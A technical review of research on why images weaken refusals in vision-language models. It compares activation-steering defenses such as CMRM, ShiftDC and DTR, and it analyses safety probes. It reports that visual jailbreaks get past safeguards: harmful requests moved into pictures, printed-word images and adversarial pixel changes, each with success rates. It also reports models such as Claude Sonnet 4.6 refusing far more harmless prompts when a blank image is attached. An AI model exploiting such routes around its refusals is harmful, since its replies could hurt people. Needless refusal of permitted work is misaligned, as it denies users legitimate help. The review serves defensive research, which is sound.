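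The plots show an image-induced shift, but they are weaker evidence that the shift causes the unsafe replies. The top layer's last-token activation determines the first word of the reply. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly all the text-only requests in VLSafe and answered more than half of those with images, so the two groups would differ at that layer even if the only difference were whether the reply began with "sorry" or "sure". Marking each point by whether the model refused would have helped, because the refused inputs with images would then show whether the image or the first word matters more. Plotting earlier layers would also have helped, since the choice of first word would affect them less.

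The plots also can't show whether the shift is only an offset or a loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests, because they include only harmful ones. After a shift like this one, a harmfulness probe could still rank inputs with images well, or it could fail completely.

*VLM-GUARD* plots LLaVA's activations for both harmful and harmless questions. The two groups were largely distinct without an image but blurred together with a blank one. This suggests that the separation was lost, but a two-dimensional plot discards almost all of an activation's several thousand dimensions. When the points include inputs with and without images, the main directions of variation may mostly reflect that difference, and harmful and harmless inputs could remain separate along a direction that the plot leaves out.

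### Reversing the shift

If the shift weakens refusals, reversing it should restore them. Liu and colleagues' correction, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), uses three last-token activations for the same request: $h_o$ with the original image, $h_c$ with a meaningless image, and $h_t$ with no image. They assume that $h_o$ is the sum of an ideal activation $h^*$, which has the picture's information without the side effect, and some multiple $\alpha$ of the shift that a meaningless image causes:

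$$h_o = h^* + \alpha\,(h_c - h_t).$$

Solving for the ideal activation gives the correction:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this equals $h_t + (h_o - h_c)$, the text-only activation plus whatever the original picture adds beyond a meaningless one. (A later formula in the paper subtracts $h_t - h_c$ instead of adding it. That would enlarge the shift, against the derivation and the stated aim, so it is probably a slip.)

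CMRM has two versions. The sample-level version computes $h_t - h_c$ separately for each input. The dataset-level version computes this difference for a set of example inputs and uses the first principal component of those differences for every new input. This is an odd way to estimate a common shift, because standard PCA subtracts the average before computing the directions of greatest variation, so it would miss a shift that was identical for every input. A plain average of the differences would capture that shift.

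On VLSafe with the original images, the dataset-level version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 5.41%, and the sample-level version lowered it to 3.15%. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.03% to about 66%. A direction computed only from VLSafe also worked on the jailbreak prompts, reducing unsafe replies from 21.52% to 6.06%.

Liu and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ worked well, and that larger values sometimes lowered the unsafe rate further but made replies less useful. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, correcting all 32 layers worked best, with an unsafe rate of 4.32% in that test, compared with 16.94% for layers 5 to 24 alone. But each layer passes its activation on to the next, so a correction at one layer is still partly present when the next layer is corrected. Even at $\alpha = 1$, the total correction across 32 layers could therefore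 exceed the shift that the image caused.

It is tempting to read these results as proof that the image-induced shift causes the unsafe replies. The difficulty is that $h_t$ comes from a harmful request without an image, which the model almost always refuses. The difference $h_t - h_c$ therefore contains whatever distinguishes an activation that leads to a refusal from one that often leads to an answer, along with the effect of the image. Adding it may simply transplant the refusal. Xu and colleagues' intervention had a similar problem, since the caption they added described the harm. Computing the difference from harmless requests alone would avoid this, because the model answers those with or without an image. If that version also restored refusals, the case for the shift as the cause would be much stronger. (Later methods divide the shift into a safety-relevant part and a remainder, or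 estimate the effect of an image from neutral colored pictures.)

CMRM also did much worse when Wei and colleagues tested it against their own defense. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the success rate of harmful requests with generated pictures from 77.3% to 73.8% on one benchmark and from 80.6% to 49.2% on another, but raised it from 39.3% to 46.2% on a third. ScienceQA accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 45.2%, far more than in the original paper. CMRM worked better on ShareGPT4V. The worse results may be partly because researchers have less reason to tune a competing method carefully, but the pictures were also different. Wei and colleagues' pictures illustrated the harmful request, and it isn't obvious how correcting for the effect of a meaningless image would remove the effect of a relevant one.

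*VLM-GUARD* instead uses directions that separate harmful from harmless text. It computes the differences between the last-token activations of paired harmful and harmless questions, without images, and finds the main directions among those differences. If the rows of a matrix $V$ hold these directions, the part of an activation $h$ that lies along them is $hV^\top V$. The paper describes projecting this part out, which leaves $h - hV^\top V$, but its formula for use during a reply adds a tuned multiple of the part. It does so only if the activation's component along the main direction is above zero, which the method takes as a sign of harm.

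With this method, the success rate of malicious requests paired with a blank image fell from 34% to 6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate also fell from 15% to 4% for the same requests without an image, so the method makes the model refuse more in general rather than specifically undoing the image's effect. The method's cutoff of zero comes from text, so an offset between image and text activations could put it in the wrong place for requests with images. If images pushed every activation above zero, the method would treat every request with an image as harmful and still score well on this test. The paper measures how fluent the replies are but not how often the method refuses harmless requests, so we can't tell whether this happens.

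### Models that refuse more with a blank image

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and newer ones can react in the opposite way. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a September 2026 study of four hosted models and seven open ones, a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse many more harmless prompts. The study's main comparison ran each prompt with no image and with the same plain white canvas. It used a set of "borderline" prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, and a set of harmful ones. The table shows results without and then with the canvas for the ten models that have results on both sets.

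| Model | Harmless borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
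| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

With 100 prompts in each set, most of the changes below ten points are not statistically significant. Among the larger changes, the blank image made Claude and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse far more harmless prompts, and made Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B give harmful replies far more often. An image therefore affects refusals even when it is blank, but the direction depends on the model.

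Claude refused 2% of ordinary instructions with or without the canvas, so it did not become more cautious about everything. The borderline prompts in the table covered only deception and harassment, but a second test with 300 prompts from ten categories gave almost the same increase in refusals, 52 points.

A blank image moved both harmless and harmful prompts toward refusal in Claude and toward an answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, though LLaVA's change for harmless prompts was too small to be reliable. A shift in whatever internal score controls refusal would produce this pattern if it went in opposite directions in the two models. The blurred groups in *VLM-GUARD*'s plot suggest instead that harmless and harmful prompts became harder to separate. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure only how many prompts fall on each side of the model's threshold, and Claude's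 harmful replies had already reached zero.

A blank image also makes the input longer, by 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and Liu and colleagues' experiment did not control for length. *The Uncontrolled Variable* controlled for it in Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding about 2,300 tokens of irrelevant text left the model's refusal rate on borderline prompts at 54%, while a blank canvas of about as many tokens raised it to 86%, so length can't explain the increase. Nobody has ruled out length as the explanation in LLaVA, where a blank image has the opposite effect.

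Refusal rates also vary with the image's color, size and content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline prompts was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large white canvas than with a small one. Claude's was 28 points higher with an image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape than with a blank canvas of the same size. Any estimate of the effect of an image therefore depends on which image the experimenter picked, which matters for methods that subtract the average activation of neutral images.

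Telling the models to ignore the image helped only a little. It reduced the increase in Claude's refusals from 54 points to 42. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted to the canvas, but even with no image attached, its refusal rate rose to 40% when a message said that any attached file was a placeholder, compared with 24% when the message only told it to respond to the text. Mentioning an attachment may be enough to trigger refusals in that model, even without image tokens.

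The researchers had no access to activations, so they can't show whether the canvas moves the last-token activation toward refusal in Claude and away from it in LLaVA. In hosted models, software around the model may also have contributed to the change in refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B gives clearer evidence because the researchers ran it without such software, and its refusals still rose by about 30 points in three separate tests.

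Safety training may explain the differences between models. A model that learned to refuse mainly from text might treat an image as a sign of an ordinary question about a picture, while one trained to refuse harmful requests with images might treat it as a sign of risk. The results fit this loosely, since the two models that became less safe already gave many harmful replies without an image. On borderline prompts, the blank image had no statistically significant effect on Qwen2-VL-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but a 28-point effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. The explanation is hard to test from the outside because the vision encoder, the training data and the safety training all changed between those releases, and any of them could be responsible.

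## A safety classifier trained on text and tested on images

Unlike a refusal rate, a probe scores each input, so it can help distinguish an offset from a loss of separation. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) fitted harmfulness probes on text and tested them on inputs in which a picture replaced part of the text. They concluded that harmful requests look safer to a model when they include pictures than when they are entirely in words, an effect they call "safety perception distortion".

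The paper, released in February 2025, tests LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, two small open models from 2023. Its abstract for the NeurIPS conference later that year contains the same claims.

### One request with a picture or a caption

The harmful inputs came from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that moves the harmful part of a request into a picture. For example, "How to make a bomb?" becomes "How to make this product?" next to a picture of a bomb. The written prompt is harmless on its own, unlike in the blank-image experiments, where all the harm was in the text.

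Zou and colleagues took 160 of these requests from eight categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They left out five other categories, such as legal advice and political lobbying, because models answer those requests even in plain text. Each request came with three pictures: a generated illustration, an image of printed words, and the illustration with the words added. For the harmless class, they took 160 instructions from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, a collection of ordinary questions about pictures, and made printed-word versions of those too.

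To get a text version of each input, they kept the prompt and replaced the picture with a caption. The model under test wrote the caption after being shown the picture and the request and told to describe the image based on the request.

They then recorded the last-token activation at every layer and fitted a separate linear classifier for each layer. They used 128 of the 160 requests in each class for training and the other 32 for testing.

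The captioning method probably favors the text version. A model prompted with "How to make this product?" is likely to name the product in its caption. The text input then includes the fact that "this product" is a bomb, while a model given the picture has to make that connection itself before it reaches the last token. But a caption that names the bomb is also evidence that the model could identify it, so if a probe then fails on the picture, we can't simply attribute the failure to the vision encoder missing the object.

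### Accuracy on text and on images

The table shows approximate accuracy in the middle layers, where 50% is chance.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and caption | Prompt and caption | 90% |
| Prompt and caption | Prompt and picture | 60% |
| Prompt and picture | Prompt and picture | 65% |

When tested on images, the text-trained classifiers mostly erred by labeling harmful inputs safe. They labeled about 95% of the harmless inputs safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. An offset between image and text activations would produce this bias toward "safe", and the bias is the main evidence for safety perception distortion.

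But an offset alone doesn't fit these figures. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 0. An accuracy of 90% in both classes on text then implies an average score of about −1.28 for harmless inputs and +1.28 for harmful ones. On images, the error rates imply averages of −1.64 and −0.52. The harmless average has dropped by about 0.4 and the harmful average by about 1.8, whereas a constant offset would have lowered both by the same amount.

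On these assumptions, the separation fell from about 2.6 standard deviations to 1.1, and AUROC fell from about 0.97 to 0.79. The best threshold would raise accuracy on images to about 71%, still far below the 90% on text. So the text probe had both problems, and moving its threshold would have fixed only the smaller one. Zou and colleagues didn't report AUROC or try another threshold, so these estimates are a rough reconstruction from rounded figures.

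The classifier trained on pictures could use any direction that separated harmful from harmless pictures, with its own threshold, and still reached only 65%. If that figure is right, no linear classifier would do well on those activations, and re-centering them wouldn't help. Using a text direction that is wrong for images would then be only part of the problem.

### Whether the separation is really gone

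The 65% accuracy is surprisingly low. The harmful and harmless inputs came from different collections and differed in much more than harm. Many MM-SafetyBench prompts follow a formula, such as asking for detailed steps to make the object shown, and LLaVA was trained on the collection that supplied the harmless inputs. A classifier can usually exploit such differences, so based on Balani and Panda's work on easy negatives, one would expect them to inflate accuracy.

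One possible explanation is too little training data. An activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and the classifier had only 256 different requests to learn from. With so few examples, a linear classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because the text classifier had the same number of examples and reached 90%. But harm in pictures may take more examples to learn. Li and colleagues' study of safety neurons found that five linear directions were enough to capture safety information from text, while images needed at least 50. A signal spread over many directions could be present in the activations and still be hard to find with 256 requests.

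The test set was also small. With 32 test requests in each class, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of up to about 12 points. The three pictures for each request add test inputs, but they aren't independent. The 5-point difference between 60% and 65% could therefore easily be due to chance.

Other probes have done much better on activations from the same model. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish inputs with a jailbreak image from inputs with a benign one. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.988 across three layers in each of five models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. But jailbreak images often contain printed instructions or have an unusual layout, so a probe could reach that figure by recognizing a type of image, without using any information about harm.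 Zou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by making printed-word versions of their harmless inputs.

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) trained a probe on 330 inputs with images, 130 of them from MM-SafetyBench, and used it to substantially reduce the success rate of attacks. A plain linear probe on the first token, trained the same way, was less accurate. This suggests that when a plain linear probe performs poorly, another method may still detect harmful inputs better using the same model.

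Wei and colleagues, who argue that models recognize harm but fail to refuse, also reported near-perfect probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their harmful requests stated the harm in the text, so their result is compatible with a loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests when the harm is only in the image.

They also criticize the kind of data that Zou and colleagues used, partly because it changes the wording of the original question (to "how to perform this activity") as well as adding a picture. That is a fair criticism of comparisons with the original question, but it doesn't apply to the probe experiment, where both versions used the same rewritten prompt and only the picture or caption differed.

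Their other objection is that a picture can't easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud or a violation of privacy. A generated illustration of fraud may just show a man at a laptop, with little in it to make the activation look harmful. This could explain some of the lost separation, but less so for the pictures with printed words, which name the activity. Separate accuracies for the three kinds of picture would have helped settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

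Wording still matters in more recent models. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe image with two prompts that had the same intent, one explicitly harmful and one innocuously phrased. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar positions on an axis for general meaning, but the explicit wording moved the activation much further toward refusal on a separate axis. The result concerns refusal at one middle layer in each model, so it doesn't show whether a harmfulness probe would fail on the innocuous version.

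### The direction of the shift

Zou and colleagues next asked whether the image-induced shift points toward "safe". At each layer they computed a difference-in-means direction from the text versions,

$$s^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{text, safe}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{text, unsafe}},$$

where each $\mu$ is an average last-token activation. They call this vector the safety-relevant shift. It points from harmful to harmless, the reverse of the direction $r$ defined earlier. They then computed the average image-induced shift for a set of harmful requests,

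$$m^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{image, unsafe}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{text, unsafe}},$$

and measured the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(m^{(l)}, s^{(l)}\big) = \frac{m^{(l)} \cdot s^{(l)}}{\lVert m^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert s^{(l)}\rVert}.$$

A positive value means that replacing the caption with the picture moves the average activation toward harmless text.

The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for those that the model refused. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.7 is very high. It means that about half of the shift's squared length lies along a single direction. Pairing the harmful text with a blank image also gave a positive similarity and some successful attacks, which is consistent with the blank-image experiments.

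Zou and colleagues describe this as a clear positive correlation between the similarity and the attack success rate, but they compared only four sets of inputs. One set contained all the harmful requests. Two others contained the successful and refused requests from that set, so their success rates are 100% and 0% by definition. The result is better described as a difference between successful and refused requests than as a correlation.

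Calling $s$ a safety direction is also problematic. The researchers chose harmful categories that the models usually refuse in text, so $s$ points from refused inputs to answered ones as well as from harmful inputs to harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that refusal dominates the activation at the last token. A request that the model is about to answer should therefore resemble other answered requests there, whether or not the model represents it as harmful. The high similarity for successful attacks may be partly due to the model answering them. The term "safety perception distortion" goes further than this evidence because it implies that the representation of harm has changed.

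The audit by Yin and colleagues found a similar but weaker alignment in more models. They compared the average shift from adding a benign image with the direction from refused to answered text prompts. The similarity was positive at all 15 combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. They used only prompts that the model refused without an image, so the shift had far more room to go toward answering than toward refusing. They also found that the average shifts from benign and jailbreak images pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every case. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from the presence of an image.

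### How ShiftDC works

If part of the shift makes harmful requests look safe, removing that part should restore refusals. Zou and colleagues propose a correction based on this idea, called Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC). It needs no further training of the model, only the direction $s$ computed in advance.

For each new input, the model first writes a caption of the picture with the request in view. A second pass through the model gives $h_{\text{cap}}$, the last-token activation for the prompt with the caption, to compare with $h_{\text{img}}$, the activation for the prompt with the picture. ShiftDC takes the difference between them, finds the part that lies along $s$, and subtracts it:

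$$\hat h = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{(h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

The rest of the difference stays in place because it should contain the visual details the model needs to answer. Liu and colleagues' CMRM instead adjusts the activation along the whole shift that a meaningless image causes.

Taking the product of both sides with $s$ shows what the correction does:

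$$\hat h \cdot s = h_{\text{img}}\cdot s - (h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}})\cdot s = h_{\text{cap}}\cdot s.$$

ShiftDC changes the picture's activation only along $s$, where it substitutes the value from the caption version.

Unlike re-centering, ShiftDC subtracts a different amount for each input, depending on how harmful the caption looks. It would therefore restore the separation along $s$ even if the image's activation contained no information about harm.

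Zou and colleagues plotted LLaVA's activations after the correction and found that harmful and harmless inputs were separated again, with most harmful ones on the harmful side of the text boundary. The formula guarantees such a separation along $s$ whenever the captions are separable, so the plot doesn't show what the picture's activation contained, although Zou and colleagues take it as a sign that ShiftDC works as intended. Like Xu and colleagues' intervention and ECSO, ShiftDC gives the model information from a written description of the harm.

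A useful control would be to subtract the average correction over many inputs from every input. If refusals recovered just as well, most of the problem would be an offset. The text classifier's error rates suggest that refusals wouldn't recover as well.

Correcting all 32 layers worked worst, possibly because the early layers have no clear safety direction. Starting in the middle layers worked best, and correcting only the last ten was not enough. The paper's example code corrects layers 10 to 31. It extracts the picture's activations before correcting any layer, so, as with CMRM, the corrections may add up across layers and overshoot the caption's value.

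### Safety and utility with ShiftDC

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6% for illustrations with printed words. Requests for legal, financial and medical advice succeeded over 90% of the time with or without the correction, so the average reduction across the other categories was larger. The next table gives the average success rate over the eight categories from the probe experiment, which exclude those requests and the other categories without clear-cut harm. In the table, ECSO replaces every picture with a caption and skips the method's usual check of the first answer.

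| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | No defense | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated illustration | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Printed words | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| Illustration with printed words | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Plain text question | 22% | – | – |

ShiftDC did at least as well as replacing the image altogether. On FigStep, a benchmark of harmful instructions printed in images, it lowered LLaVA's rate from 62.4% to 8.5%.

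In the undefended models, illustrations without words succeeded no more often than plain text questions, and the large increase came entirely from pictures that contained words. Averaged over all 13 categories, the rate for illustrations was also below the rate for text in three of the five models, about equal in a fourth, and slightly higher only in LLaVA-1.6-34B. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a picture of something harmful is enough to get past a model's refusals. It also contrasts with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that ten models refused requests written in images more often than harmful scenes.

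The scoring may explain some of this. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a word or phrase from a list of rejection keywords. A vague, harmless reply to an unclear illustration would therefore count as a success. The list includes "However", "In fact" and "avoid", so a harmful reply containing one of these terms could count as a refusal.

In Yin and colleagues' audit, the measured effect depended heavily on how refusals were scored. Subtracting the average image shift at a single layer raised refusals by an average of 41 points when they searched for refusal words at the start of the reply, but by only 8 points when a language model judged the replies. The judge had already counted many of the uncorrected replies as refusals, including soft refusals without the usual words, so there was less room for an increase. A random change of the same size had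 almost no effect under either measure.

In the original tests, ShiftDC had almost no effect on performance on ordinary tasks. It changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about pictures, from 30.5 to 30.4, while replacing pictures with captions lowered the score to 25.4. ShiftDC's small effect makes sense because a harmless picture and its caption should have similar positions along $s$, which leaves little to subtract. When Zou and colleagues asked the models directly whether harmless requests were harmful, ShiftDC changed the share of wrong answers by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points.

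The audit also tests a "ShiftDC-like" defense, which raised refusals from 21% to 90% at a late layer of Qwen2-VL-2B but lowered them from 26% to 17% at an early layer of Pixtral-12B. It subtracts the difference between the average shift for jailbreak images and the average shift for benign images. The name is misleading because, unlike ShiftDC, the defense uses neither captions nor a direction from text, so its results are weak evidence about ShiftDC itself.

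### The same projection without a caption

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, started from the same measurement. They computed a direction $d$ from the average activation of harmful text to that of harmless text, using 32 prompts of each kind, and measured the safety-relevant part of the shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}})\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

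This is the signed length of the vector that ShiftDC subtracts. They object that ShiftDC's captions are slow to write and can leave out important details, such as small pixel changes an attacker has made to get past the model's refusals.

Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) therefore does not use the caption. It multiplies each image token by a weight between 0 and 1, and uses a few steps of gradient descent to find weights that move the last-token activation toward the harmful side of $d$. A penalty limits how far the activation moves from its original value. DTR then drops the image tokens with the lowest weights, and the model answers using the remaining reweighted tokens.

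The method relies on harmful requests moving further than harmless ones under this procedure, and they did in a test with 100 of each. The harmful requests came from the jailbreak benchmark HADES and the harmless ones from MM-Vet, so the two sets also differed in wording and type of picture. A harder test would use the same prompt for both, such as a request for steps to make the object shown, with a grenade in one picture and a cake in the other.

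DTR's comparison with other defenses is also an independent test of ShiftDC. It used GPT-4o instead of a keyword list to judge whether replies were harmful. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Attack | No defense | ShiftDC | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, illustration | 71.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed words | 75.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| HADES, illustration | 41.7% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
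| HADES, illustration with adversarial pixel changes | 75.3% | 61.3% | 2.4% |
| JailBreakV-28K, blank image | 47.3% | 29.1% | 7.3% |

ShiftDC still had a large effect on MM-SafetyBench under the stricter scoring, but it did little against adversarial pixel changes. This would make sense if those changes also affect the activation in directions other than $s$, which ShiftDC doesn't correct. With a blank image, the success rate remaining after ShiftDC is 29.1%, also well above DTR's.

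ShiftDC had larger drawbacks here than in the original paper. In a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, it lowered the MM-Vet recognition score from 50.3 to 44.7 and the math score from 29.2 to 23.4. It also raised the average time per harmless query from 3.65 to 10.66 seconds, while DTR raised it to 4.01 seconds. The researchers who ran this comparison had a competing method, as did Wei and colleagues when they tested CMRM.

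DTR is better evidence than ShiftDC that image tokens contain usable information about harm. In one example, the model was given a picture of a grenade and asked for steps to make the object shown. After reweighting, it refused to explain how to make an explosive device, although no caption identified the object. At least in that case, the information was in the image tokens. The probe's poor accuracy on MM-SafetyBench pictures may reflect how little of this information reaches the last token in a form a linear classifier can use.

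A low attack success rate can include harmless replies that aren't refusals. When Jiang, Liang and colleagues suppressed the image tokens with the highest weights, the model often gave such replies, apparently because it could no longer identify what was in the image. DTR also searches for weights that push the activation toward the harmful side, so a refusal after reweighting shows that the image tokens can support a refusal, but not that the model represented the request as harmful beforehand.

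## The layers at which image tokens come to resemble text

The grenade example suggests that image tokens can contain the information needed for a refusal. Whether a mechanism learned from text can use that information may depend on how early in the language model the image tokens start to resemble text. Published studies place this point anywhere from the first layer to the last few, and report that in one model it never occurs. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Apart from a single example, they used ordinary content such as animals, fruit and street scenes, so they provide only indirect evidence about harmful content.

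### Separate cones with matching content

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), Shukor and Cord reported two results that seem to conflict. They connected frozen language models, mainly Vicuna-7B (the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B), to encoders for images, video and audio, and trained only the connecting module. At each layer they averaged an example's image tokens into one vector and its text tokens into another, much as Xu and colleagues did. Text averages were similar to one another, as were averages for images from different datasets, but image and text averages were much less similar to each other. Each modality stayed in its own narrow cone in every layer.

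Shukor and Cord then took the highest cosine similarity between any single image token and any single text token in each example. This similarity rose through the network, especially in the middle layers, and was highest in the deep layers. They call the effect implicit alignment because no part of the training objective requires it.

The maximum similarity over thousands of token pairs will be fairly high even for unrelated content, so mismatched captions make a useful baseline. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this baseline in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, with 1,000 photographs in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched image-caption pairs from that of matching pairs, and found that matching pairs were more similar. They focus on relative similarity because absolute values are hard to interpret in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

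A small invented example shows how both of Shukor and Cord's results can hold at once. Suppose activations have only three coordinates, the first for modality and the other two for content:

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| The word "dog" | (0, 1, 0) |
| The word "cat" | (0, 0, 1) |
| Photograph of a dog | (10, 1, 0) |
| Photograph of a cat | (10, 0, 1) |

The dog photograph is 10 units from the word "dog" and only 1.4 from the cat photograph. Its cosine similarity is 0.10 with "dog" and 0.99 with the cat photograph. By these measures the modalities are far apart, but the dog photograph's nearest word is still "dog", because its cosine similarity with the word "cat" is 0. If we subtract the average photograph, (10, 0.5, 0.5), from each photograph and the average word, (0, 0.5, 0.5), from each word, the dog photograph and the word "dog" both become (0, 0.5, −0.5).

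In real activations, the gap may not be a constant offset. Even so, two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions if one measures raw distance and the other measures centered directions.

### Reading image tokens with features learned from text

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used sparse autoencoders to look for a transition from one layer to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

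$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most strengths at zero. The dictionary typically has 10 to 100 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as dogs. An autoencoder trained on text learns the combinations of features that text produces. If it reconstructs an image token badly or uses an unusual number of features, the token differs from text in at least some respect.

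The researchers connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2B, froze both, and trained a linear projector between them. Because the language model did not change, they could reuse sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its text activations. They measured the autoencoders' reconstruction error and the share of active features at each of the 256 image positions in 5,000 examples, using text with the same visual information as a baseline. In another test, on 1,000 examples, they removed very common features, took the three strongest remaining ones in each picture, and asked GPT-4o whether any feature's description matched something in the picture.

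All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that point.

However, reconstruction error is a strict test because it includes any offset. In the example above, the first coordinate is always zero for words, so an autoencoder trained on words would have no feature for it. It would reconstruct the dog photograph as (0, 1, 0), with a squared error of 100, even though it got the content exactly right. Squared error also grows with the length of the vectors, and Shukor and Cord found that image tokens started out much longer than text tokens in their LLaVA-type model, so length alone could account for part of the early error. Testing feature descriptions avoids some of these problems, but an unusual input can activate irrelevant features strongly enough to hide the relevant ones.

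Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements in more models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, image tokens again came to resemble text only in late layers. They never did in Llama-3.1-8B, where reconstruction error stayed high throughout the network and the strongest features rarely matched the image.

They then added the autoencoder's reconstruction error on image tokens to the projector's training loss. With this change, image tokens matched text on these measures from the first layer in all the language models. So convergence at layer 18 isn't a general feature of vision-language models. The basic architecture allows image tokens to resemble text from the start, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

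Kravets and colleagues also tested whether editing image tokens with text features changed the model's output as intended. They selected the image tokens covering an object, then subtracted the text feature for that object or added the feature for a different one. A judge model scored the resulting description from 0 to 2, with 2 for a successful edit that left the rest of the scene intact. The table shows average scores for Gemma-2-2B.

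| Vision encoder | Removal, ordinary training | Removal, constrained | Replacement, ordinary training | Replacement, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The constraint made text features work well on image tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, but made them work slightly worse on tokens from CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute this difference to where the features activate. When a feature for an object was active, the image token that activated it most strongly lay on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% of the time with CLIP. With CLIP, editing only the object's own tokens would then miss much of the information about it. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a text direction will have its intended effect at a given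 image token.

### Content that is readable before it is shared

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, averaged the image tokens at various layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B and trained linear probes to tell apart the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The probes did about as well as classifiers built directly on modern vision encoders. A linear probe trained on images can therefore identify a picture's class from the early layers onward, but this doesn't show that a direction learned from text could do the same.

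The researchers tested whether text directions could change what the model described. They first added the difference between two classes' average image activations to every image token, and this changed the description. For example, pushing a picture of hay bales toward "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. They then tried the corresponding difference between the class names, computed from either the unembedding matrix or text activations at the same layer. These text directions worked no better than random vectors.

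A constant offset can't explain the failure, because it cancels when one text activation is subtracted from another. The directions from one class to another seem to differ between text and images, at least when both come from the same layer. But changing a description is a harder test than reading a probe's score, because a text probe can work if the image's class direction has some consistent component along the probe's weights, and that component could be too small to change what the model writes.

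Rajaram and colleagues also asked when the model uses its image tokens. Adding the image-derived directions had less effect at later layers. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions, so they conclude that the information has moved to the text tokens by then. The coherence score is weak evidence for this because it rates how sound the text is, so a fluent description of the wrong picture could score well. The declining effect of the image-derived directions is better evidence.

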